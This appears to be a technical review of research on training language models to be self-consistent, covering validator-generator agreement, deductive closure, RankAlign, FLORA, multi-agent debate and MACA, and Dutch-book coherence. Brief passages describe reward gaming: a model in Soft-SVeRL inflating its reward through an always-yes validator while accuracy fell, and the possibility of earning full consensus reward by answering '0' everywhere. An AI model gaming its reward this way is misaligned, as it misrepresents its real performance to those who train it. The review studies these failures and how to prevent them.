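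The filter improves the data if the two roles make different mistakes. For example, suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the validator correctly judges 80% of both right and wrong answers. Then 48% of all answers are right and accepted and 8% are wrong and accepted, so 86% of the accepted answers are right. But if the validator accepts every wrong answer because both roles share a misconception, and still rejects 20% of the right ones, only 55% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% without a filter.

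Three rounds of training on filtered pairs raised agreement in Alpaca-30B, an early open model, from 65.1% to 94.1% on six tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to rewriting sentences in a given style. One round on unfiltered pairs left it at 63.4%. Averaged over the tasks, the validator's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.88, while the generator's score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 in two rounds and then fell to 0.74. Most of that drop came from a task that required changing one number in a sum such as 4×19+3×11 to reach a new total. Between the first and third rounds, agreement on this task rose from 82% to 97% while the generator's accuracy fell from 63% to 48%.

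Li and colleagues also found that when one role is much stronger than the other, only the weaker one improves. On trivia questions, for example, the validator got better but the generator did no better than with unfiltered training. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, agreement on rewriting rose from 61% to 82%, but the generator became slightly worse.

### Training on what a claim implies

Consistency fine-tuning compares two outputs about a single answer, but a claim also has consequences for other claims. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have a model write a claim, called a seed, and then list statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it. The model gives each statement $r_j$ a probability of being true. The method then searches for the most probable set of labels $T=(t_1,t_2,\dots)$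 that respects the logical relations:

$$T^{*}=\arg\max_{T}\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j),$$

where $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 otherwise. Finally, the model trains on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, it also learns to call the others false.

Suppose the seed is "Obama was born in Chicago", with a probability of 0.6. It implies "Obama was born in Illinois" (0.3) and contradicts "Obama was born in Hawaii" (0.9). Labelling each statement separately gives true, false, true, which is inconsistent. The only consistent labelling that keeps the seed true has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. Labelling Hawaii true and the other two false gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, the highest of any consistent labelling, so the method rejects the seed. The method checks each statement only against the seed, so once the seed is false, it would also allow Illinois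 and Hawaii to be true together.

With Llama-2-7B, the method raised accuracy on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels beyond four examples in the prompt. Training on the seeds alone, with the model's own labels, gave 80.0%. Adding the implications and contradictions without the consistency check gave 77.5%, so the extra statements helped only after the check had corrected their labels. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers also checked a sample from a related experiment by hand and found that about a quarter of the supposed implications and contradictions were invalid.

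The training also made the model more coherent. When given pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, it called both true in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4% before training. A version trained only on contradictions did so in just 12.0% of pairs, but it got both claims right slightly less often (47.6% of pairs against 49.6%).

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the procedure cannot lower accuracy on a question if two conditions hold. The seeds for that question must be right with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct seed must multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least $1/p^*$ on average. If the seeds are right 80% of the time, for example, a correct one must multiply that chance by at least 1.25. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the model's statements already are. The researchers also warn that the same procedure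 could train a model on false claims that are consistent with each other.

### Agreement over a whole ranking

Both methods treat agreement as a yes-or-no matter. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) argues that agreement should cover every candidate answer, including ones the model would rarely produce, since people also use models to judge text written by others. Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, for instance, judges that poodles are mammals but gives "mammal" a low probability as the continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" is its most likely continuation, but it judges that olives are not fruit.

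RankAlign scores each candidate twice, in log-odds. The generator's score is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word). The validator's score is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Agreement is measured as the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates, here multiplied by 100. It is 100 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

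Training uses pairs of candidates, which may belong to different questions. Let $w$ be the candidate to which the generator gives clearly the higher probability, and $l$ the other. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid w)-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid l)\big]\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. This moves the validator towards the generator's ranking. A reverse version takes the order from the validator and trains the generator.

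The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on naming categories (a bee is an insect) and on trivia. The generator's figure is its mean reciprocal rank, which gives a right answer 100 if the generator ranks it first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. Ordinary fine-tuning uses known right answers. The preference-training baseline, DPO, teaches the validator to prefer "Yes" to "No" when the generator's score is above average.

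| Method | Categories: correlation | Categories: generator | Trivia: correlation | Trivia: generator | Trivia: right answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 52.8 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.7 | 72.7 | 18.4 | 59.3 | 99.9 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 73.0 | 66.1 | 20.1 | 59.3 | 99.9 |
| DPO | 80.8 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| RankAlign, validator moves | 94.2 | 22.1 | 56.8 | 9.6 | 39.8 |
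| RankAlign, generator moves | 87.1 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 17.0 | 99.9 |

Adjusting the validator raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average across models and tasks, more than any baseline. But accuracy did not rise with it, and on trivia the generator's score fell from 52.8 to 9.6, even though the loss contains only the validator's outputs. The two roles share weights, so training one can damage the other.

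The validator can fail too, because the loss depends only on the order of its scores. Lowering all of them by the same amount does not change the loss. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had a correlation of 65.4 on trivia, up from 19.3, but its validator rejected every right answer. Before training, it had accepted 64.3% of them.

Rodriguez and colleagues used an anchor, measuring each score relative to the untrained model's. This repaired much of the damage to Gemma, as the generator's trivia score recovered to 45.4 and the correlation rose further, to 67.5. The same change made Llama-3.2-3B's generator, which had been unharmed, worse on trivia.

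### Separating correctness from frequency

RankAlign treats the generator's probability as a sign of how good an answer is. But that probability also depends on how common the phrase is, and "heart attack" is more common than "myocardial infarction" even though they mean the same thing. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction for this and build it into a training method called FLORA.

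The derivation imagines an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are correct. When asked for a correct answer, it gives only answers it believes correct, and when asked for an incorrect one, only answers it believes incorrect. Let $p_V(y)$ be its probability that $y$ is correct, $a(y)$ the average probability that it says $y$ on request for a correct answer when it believes $y$ correct, and $b(y)$ the equivalent for incorrect answers. The probabilities of producing $y$ under the two requests are then

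$$p_G(y)=p_V(y)\,a(y),\qquad p_{G'}(y)=\big(1-p_V(y)\big)\,b(y).$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)}=\frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)}\cdot\frac{b(y)}{a(y)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ both mainly reflect how common the phrase is, they roughly cancel. The validator's log-odds should then match a corrected generator score, $\log p_G(y)-\log p_{G'}(y)$. These invented numbers show the effect for a question that asks for a noble gas, where helium and oganesson are both correct:

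| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.00004 | −6.2 | 3.9 |
| Oxygen | 0.05 | 0.25 | −3.0 | −1.6 |

The raw score puts oxygen, which is wrong, above oganesson. The corrected score puts the two noble gases level and oxygen well below them.

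The ratio $b/a$ is unlikely to be exactly 1. Only seven elements share the probability of being named as a noble gas, while far more words can serve as a wrong answer, so $b$ will often be much smaller than $a$. FLORA compares only answers to the same question, so the ratio cancels out if it is the same for all of them. It still causes errors if it varies from one answer to the next.

FLORA then uses preference training to make the corrected scores follow the validator's order. It also fine-tunes both roles on labelled answers and leaves out pairs in which the validator's order conflicts with a known label. One version gets $p_{G'}$ by prompting for a wrong answer. Another version, which needs less compute, instead uses the probability of the answer text with no question before it.

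The main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the table above, the raw score ranks helium above oxygen but oganesson below it, so its AUROC is 50%, no better than guessing. The corrected score has an AUROC of 100%.

The correction helps even without training. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as "use no commas", it raised Gemma-2-9B's generator AUROC from 57.5% to 81.0%. It doesn't always bring the two roles closer, though. On the HumanEval programming problems, the version of the correction that needs less compute raised Gemma-4-31B's AUROC from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4.

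After training, FLORA's largest lead in AUROC was 7.3 points, on HumanEval with Gemma-4-31B, where it reached 94.2% and RankAlign's loss reached 86.9%. Its correlation there was 76.3, about 27 points above consistency fine-tuning, the best earlier method. On IFEval with Gemma-2-9B, its correlation was also 27 points above the next best result, which came from the untrained model. Training without the frequency correction lowered AUROC by 1.6 to 6.6 points, depending on the task.

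FLORA had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of task and model and tied for the highest in a fifth. On HumanEval with Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.1%, compared with 88.9% for FLORA. The version that prompts for wrong answers scored lower than the untrained model on IFEval with both models.

The HumanEval results call for particular caution because the researchers made correct answers improbable by changing the variable names in every correct solution to uppercase. A model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by the capital letters alone, which might explain some of the large gains for FLORA and for ordinary fine-tuning. All the tests also rank fixed sets of answers, so Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the answer the model would give becomes more accurate.

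### Which role should move

RankAlign and FLORA differ in whether they adjust the validator or the generator. The argument for adjusting the validator is that generating text is close to what a model learns in its original training, which often leaves its probabilities well calibrated, while later training teaches it to judge and can worsen calibration. Adjusting the validator produced the higher correlation, but adjusting the generator more than doubled the generator's score on the category task, so the method that most improves agreement doesn't necessarily give the highest accuracy.

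For facts, the validator is usually more reliable than the generator. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a set of invented facts and then on unrelated material. The models soon lost the ability to produce the facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The exception is a fact that has changed, because the validator still accepts the old answer. Training the generator to match the validator could then bring that answer back.

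If true labels are available, training the validator alone may be enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions, with rewards based on reference answers in both cases. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.9% on six benchmarks after learning to solve and 38.4% after learning to judge, with solutions about a quarter as long. Learning to solve improved judging less reliably, raising the 7B model's accuracy as a judge from 64.5% to 68.8% but lowering the 3B model's from 59.8% to 55.2%.

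A generator can improve beyond what a fixed validator can judge reliably. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the validator while the generator trained gave worse results on all five benchmarks than updating both, and the frozen validator made more and more errors.

Training both roles is dangerous when their reward comes from the model itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) split each IFEval-style prompt into a checklist and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere for the share of items that its own validator marked as met. The model can raise this reward by writing better responses or by outputting "yes" more often as the validator. Over 400 training steps, the reward rose while accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. It is the same degenerate solution that Li and colleagues designed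 their random prompts to exclude.

Three changes prevented the collapse: adding labelled examples of met and unmet requirements, retraining the validator on the generator's recent responses, and penalizing "yes" votes on responses that failed overall. Accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Using the untrained model as a fixed validator also avoided the collapse but didn't help, with accuracy at 73.8% after 200 steps. With OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the fixed validator, the same generator reached 84.0% in the same number of steps.

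## Copies that debate, and a model trained on what they agree on

Consistency fine-tuning and its successors compare a model's answer with the same model's judgment of that answer. Another way to get training data, which needs no validator, is to have several copies of a model answer the same question and treat the majority answer as correct.

In 2023, Du and colleagues let the copies read one another's work before settling on an answer, a procedure called multi-agent debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes how each copy first answers alone, then in every later round sees the other copies' latest responses and may keep or revise its own. A majority vote over the final answers decides the result, whereas in other forms of debate a judge picks the winner. Du and colleagues reported that debate was more accurate than a single model on arithmetic and factual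 questions.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gives examples of debates that helped and others that did harm. In one, three copies of a small model had to price an $80 jacket and $50 pants after a 20% discount. They first answered $156, $104 and $74. After reading the others' work, the two that were wrong corrected their arithmetic and switched to $104, the right answer. In another, the copies had to work out when a couple should leave home for an 8:00 pm flight if they wanted to reach the airport two hours early and the journey took an hour. The copies first answered 7:00 pm, 9:00 pm and 5:00 pm. In the second round, the copy that had answered 7:00 pm switched to 9:00 pm, an hour after takeoff, so the right answer of 5:00 pm lost the vote two to one.

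### Turning a debate into training data

Samanta and colleagues' method, MACA (multi-agent consensus alignment), trains a model on the results of such debates. Three copies debate for two rounds, so they read one another's answers once. Let $y_m$ be the final reasoning trace of copy $m$, $a_m$ its final answer, and $\hat a$ the majority answer. The method splits the traces into two groups:

$$G^{+}=\{y_m : a_m=\hat a\},\qquad G^{-}=\{y_m : a_m\neq\hat a\}.$$

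Training then favors the agreeing traces over the dissenting ones, without using the correct answers.

One of the paper's questions asks how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One copy correctly worked out 25 miles per gallon and answered 300 miles. The other two muddled the units and answered 48. In the second round, the first of these repeated its answer, and 48 won the vote. In a training set, this debate would put two wrong traces in $G^{+}$ and the right one in $G^{-}$. Samanta and colleagues compare four training objectives, each of which would use the debate differently:

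- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the two traces that end in 48 and ignores the third.
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model write eight new solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer is 48 and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the group's average reward. If five solutions end in 48, each of them scores 0.375 and each of the other three scores −0.625.
- DPO, a form of preference training, pairs each agreeing trace with each dissenting one. Here it gets two pairs, with the 300-mile solution as the worse trace in both.
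- KTO also uses both groups but doesn't need pairs. It makes each agreeing trace more probable and each dissenting trace less probable, with weights to balance the two groups. It can therefore learn from a unanimous debate, which gives DPO nothing to compare.

DPO measures each trace's log-probability relative to the starting model's, which helps keep the trained model close to the starting one. The training prompts include the other copies' first-round answers, so the model also learns how to respond to them.

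Unlike in the fuel example, the majority is usually right. Over 742 problems, 68.0% of agreeing responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of dissenting ones. The gap was smaller when responses were chosen by the model's own log-probabilities, with 51.5% of chosen responses and 33.2% of rejected ones correct. Training pushes the model away from dissenting responses, including the more than a quarter that were correct. These wrong labels don't always do lasting damage. After training, all three copies correctly answered 300 to the fuel question, presumably because the model had learned better methods from other problems.

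### Gains in debate and alone

The researchers trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They used 1,500 training questions and 500 test questions for each dataset. MATH contains high-school problems that need several steps, and MathQA contains multiple-choice word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-8B, both for the majority after a debate and for one copy answering alone.

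| Training | MATH, debate | MATH, alone | GSM8K, debate | GSM8K, alone | MathQA, debate | MathQA, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.80 | 22.93 | 74.00 | 57.93 | 44.60 | 29.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.13 | 23.16 | 66.27 | 42.09 | 44.13 | 30.84 |
| GRPO | 45.93 | 29.66 | 81.53 | 62.45 | 57.27 | 33.07 |
| KTO | 53.93 | 39.42 | 81.00 | 72.36 | 62.00 | 38.42 |
| DPO | 59.67 | 46.00 | 81.93 | 77.36 | 69.27 | 51.18 |

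On MATH, a single copy trained with DPO did better than three untrained copies in debate. Imitating the majority barely helped, and on GSM8K it made results worse, so the dissenting traces seem to supply much of the useful information. The training curves support this, because the dissenting traces became much less probable while the agreeing ones changed little. But DPO wasn't always the best objective. For Phi-4B alone on MATH, DPO and KTO had almost no effect, while GRPO added 2.8 points.

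The copies also agreed more after training. In debates between copies of Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Agreement among 20 separately sampled answers rose from 26.4% to 54.0%.

### How much of the gain was learning to finish

To save computation, Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens and quantised the models to 4 bits per weight. The token limit affected the results considerably. On MATH, 82.8% of the untrained Qwen-2B's responses were cut off. An unfinished response usually has no final answer to count towards a majority, so training on the majority also teaches a model to be brief.

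The appendices report tests of the two smallest models with a limit of 512 tokens. The trained versions learned from all three mathematics datasets, with debates still limited to 256 tokens. GPQA, which they did not train on, contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Trained, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
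| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2B, GPQA | 0.5 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3B, GPQA | 0.7 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 23.7 |

For Llama-3B, doubling the limit on answer length raised the MATH score more than training did. With the higher limit, the gain from training shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4 on MATH and disappeared on GSM8K. Qwen-2B kept most of its gains. Samanta and colleagues attribute between 69% and 100% of the improvements to better reasoning, and none of Qwen-2B's gain on MATH to finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where raising the limit alone tripled the untrained model's score.

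Some of the improvement remains without either restriction. At full precision and with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which left no response unfinished, training raised Qwen-2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.8% to 75.5% and Llama-3B's on MathQA from 45.1% to 60.9%. Qwen-2B gained 6 points on MATH, compared with 15 under the original restrictions. Quantisation made little difference to the size of the gains. The paper has no such tests for Llama-8B, so it isn't clear how much of its rise on MATH from 22.93% to 46.00% would remain.

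The results on other subjects also need careful interpretation. The paper highlights gains of 16.3 points on GPQA and 11.6 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which is higher than any GPQA score in the table. The models improved there mainly because they had learned to give an answer in the required form. The CommonsenseQA result is better evidence of transfer. Llama-3B rose from 53.0% to 64.0% after training on all three datasets, and about half of that gain remained when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

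A further experiment replaced the majority labels with true ones. With DPO, Llama-8B alone then scored 45.1% on MATH, compared with 46.4% for majority labels. Samanta and colleagues conclude that a model's own consensus can replace correct answers in training. But both kinds of label count an unfinished response as a failure, so the scores would also be similar if the model had mainly learned to finish in time.

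### Debate and voting with the same amount of computation

If debate produces better answers only because it uses more of them, a vote over the same number of separate answers should do as well. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 23 open models. They compared three copies debating for three rounds, which produces nine responses, with a vote over nine independent samples. Averaged over four tasks, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Voting was 2.3 points ahead on commonsense questions, and the other three tasks were effectively ties. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the copies reread one another's responses.

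Debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But using the same computation to generate independent answers worked as well. Combining different models didn't change this, since mixed teams scored about a point lower in debate than in a vote among the same models.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose a copy gives each possible answer $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, with a total weight of $A$, and produces answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_k/A$. It then sees $n$ answers from copies with the same weights and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, its new probability of giving answer $k$ is

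$$\frac{\alpha_k+n\,\alpha_k/A}{A+n}=\frac{\alpha_k}{A},$$

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates move the copies towards right or wrong answers, but these movements cancel out on average.

Voting can still help because independent errors partly cancel out. If there are two possible answers and each of nine independent voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If all nine always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore reduce the benefit of voting without changing the copies' average accuracy.

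In this model the copies count answers but don't judge the reasoning behind them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which a response that strongly reflects the right idea makes correct answers more likely in the next round. Under further conditions, debate can then be more accurate than the initial vote. The two theories differ mainly on whether a copy can recognise a good argument when most of the other copies are wrong.

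In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), when most copies of a model started with the right answer, the debate ended with it more than 97% of the time, for every model tested. When the majority started out wrong, results differed much more between models, and weaker models were poor at telling good reasoning from bad.

Debate does sometimes beat voting with equal computation. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer unstated properties of products from text and pictures. With ten model calls each, debate scored 87.91% and voting 86.69%. The paper attributes this to the copies' ability to combine different clues, such as a product's packing dimensions and its appearance. The advantage is small, and longer debates aren't necessarily better. On questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the number of rounds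 before the vote increased.

### Agreement on the same mistake

Training on a majority answer treats agreement as evidence of correctness. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the copies reach their answers independently, and debate makes them less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared majority answers before and after debates among three copies, using three different models. The majority was little more accurate after debate, but the number of questions on which all the copies gave the same wrong answer consistently increased. The copies also became much more likely to be right or wrong together. Unanimous agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than three matching answers given separately.

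Copies can also make the same choices without influencing one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of a model began building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic warns that when one copy makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

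In another experiment, groups of four copies chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had the information they needed but failed to use it. According to Anthropic, members either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed, as also happens in human groups.

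The setting differs from MACA, where every copy sees the whole question. But a correct reasoning step that only one copy finds is similar to a fact that only one member knows. If the other copies ignore that step, MACA labels the trace containing it as the one to avoid. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that stronger models handle this problem better, though even groups of Mythos 5 copies fell well short of one copy with all the facts.

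Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) examined panels of up to eight AI reviewers from different model families, using 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even the combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

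The AI reviewers then went through the stages of a real review, including the authors' reply and a discussion. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that reading one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but not closer to human ratings. When nine models made the final decision from AI-written reviews, they unanimously disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they used human-written reviews. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the conference, since human ratings are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. But they were the only measure available, and by that measure the models' convergence was no sign of greater accuracy. The researchers tried six remedies, such as more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

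### When debate gives better training labels

Debate might produce better training data than voting even if it is no better at answering questions. Samanta and colleagues compared MACA with versions of two existing methods that train on a majority vote. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards new answers that match the majority. ScPO (self-consistency preference optimization) trains the model to prefer majority responses to minority ones. The versions Samanta and colleagues tested took the majority from the first round, before the copies had read one another's answers. The table gives the accuracy of a single copy. Its scores before training differ from those in the earlier tables.

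| Test and training | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 9.4 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 36.0 |
| MATH, TTRL | 27.4 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| MATH, ScPO | 11.7 | 43.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| MATH, MACA with DPO | 26.1 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K, none | 26.4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, TTRL | 50.9 | 50.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 |
| GSM8K, ScPO | 42.3 | 74.4 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, MACA with DPO | 50.2 | 76.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

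MACA scored highest in six of the eight cases and was close behind TTRL in the other two. The comparison with ScPO is more informative because MACA and ScPO both use DPO. TTRL uses GRPO, which had already done worse than DPO on most tests. MACA beat ScPO in every case, by 7 to 14 points on MATH and 1 to 8 on GSM8K.

This supports the use of debate, but it doesn't show that debate labels would beat a vote with the same amount of computation. A debate with three copies and two rounds produces six responses, while the first-round vote uses only three. A weak model often gives three different answers, so a random tie-break decides the label. A vote over six separate answers would have fewer such ties and might close some of the gap. Unlike ScPO's training examples, MACA's also contain responses to other copies' reasoning, which may be useful practice regardless of the label.

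Debate labels should therefore help most when the copies' first answers are scattered, at least one is right, and the other copies can recognise that it is right. The jacket question met all three conditions. Debate has less to add when most first answers are already correct, and MACA's lead over ScPO was indeed smallest on GSM8K with Llama-3B and Phi-4B. Debate can do harm when a wrong answer is persuasive, as on the airport question. If no copy can solve a problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce. Qwen-2B scored zero on 40 mathematics competition problems both before and after training with the 256-token limit.

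### What repeated training reinforces

A trained model can hold new debates and train on their results. Samanta and colleagues ran three cycles of debate and training. Answering alone, Llama-8B scored 44.5% on MATH after the first cycle, 44.7% after the second and 44.9% after the third. In debate, it scored 58.2%, 60.4% and 59.8%. Llama-3B scored 72.0%, 74.6% and 70.8% when debating GSM8K problems. Nearly all the improvement came in the first cycle, and the models did not collapse in the next two.

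Longer training could be risky because it can reinforce a wrong majority answer. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for giving the majority answer and loses $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the model that started the cycle. The policy with the highest payoff multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 7.4 when $\lambda=0.5$. If a model starts with a probability of 0.45 for a wrong answer and 0.40 for the right one, and the majority answer is the more probable one, the wrong answer rises to 0.86 after one cycle and 0.98 after two. The right answer falls to 0.10 and then to 0.02. The wrong answer would stay at 0.86 if the penalty were measured from the original model in every cycle.

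For a question taken alone, training therefore amplifies whichever answer was most common at the start. It can make a single copy as accurate as a large vote among copies of the original model, but no more accurate. Any further improvement has to come from training on other questions, as seems to have happened with the fuel problem. Once the copies agree on everything, GRPO gives every response a score of zero and DPO has no pairs to train on, so training stops whether the shared answers are right or wrong.

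A model can also earn the full reward without reasoning. If it answers "0" to every mathematics problem, it always agrees with its copies, much as a validator can earn full reward by always answering "yes". Three cycles are too few to show whether MACA would eventually collapse in this way. Training on majority votes can lower accuracy much sooner, however. In the comparison above, TTRL lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22 points for Llama-3B and 13.5 points for Llama-8B.

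## A trader that bets against the model's contradictions

A trader game sets the model against an opponent that profits when the model's answers conflict, whereas most of the games so far reward the players for agreeing. The model states probabilities, the opponent uses them as prices for bets, and the model loses what the opponent wins. The model can guard against these losses only by making its probabilities consistent with one another.

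The bets are Dutch books, like the one against the forecasts of rain and no rain, and follow a scheme that the statistician Bruno de Finetti set out in the 1930s. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.4, a trader can sell it a ticket on each that pays $1 if correct. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out only $1, for a sure profit of 20 cents on a total stake of $2, or 0.1 per unit staked. All profits below are per unit staked.

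In general, let $q_i$ be the price of claim $i$ and $x_i$ the number of tickets the trader buys on it, with a minus sign for tickets sold. In each possible world $w$, let $w_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

$$\max_{\sum_i |x_i|\le 1}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i x_i\,(w_i-q_i).$$

The trader chooses the tickets that make the worst case as profitable as possible. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly if the list of possible worlds is short. This worst-case profit is zero exactly when the prices are coherent. Otherwise, it equals the smallest shift that would make them coherent. In the example, that shift is 0.1 for each price, from 0.8 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.3.

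Philosophers dispute whether this makes incoherent beliefs irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can refuse to bet, and if the same bets were reversed, the person with incoherent beliefs would be sure to win. These objections matter less in training, where the model has to trade at its stated prices and the opponent picks the direction. Another objection still applies there. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth might reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, but de Finetti's standard requires a probability of 1 if it is one.

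### Traders with limited time

A reasoner safe from every trader would have to know every logical truth. For example, if it sets a price strictly between 0 and 1 on the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a trader who has computed the digit makes a sure profit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which uses this example, addresses the problem by limiting the trader.

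In logical induction, a reasoner publishes prices for logical statements every day while a slow process proves theorems. Traders study past prices and place orders, but their planning time each day may grow only polynomially with the number of days. The reasoner's prices are good enough if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One simple trader compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

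*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that such prices must come to reflect every pattern a fast program can find, because otherwise some trader would exploit the pattern. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, for example, the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" settles near 10% for large $n$, long before anyone has computed the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. For any single trader whose orders change smoothly with the prices, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one and finds prices that leave the combined trader with almost nothing to gain. They call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing time inefficiently and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. But the idea of a bounded trader carries over to language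 models, which also can't work out everything that follows from what they know.

### How exploitable models are

Andrews and Sarkar solved the linear program for 15 language models. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events concerning the next day's return, using a separate conversation for each event. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A trader who buys tickets on the first two events and sells one on the third makes a third of that difference, 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

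The average profit ranged from 0.002 against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast better. The rank correlation between profit and the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, was 0.91. But accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

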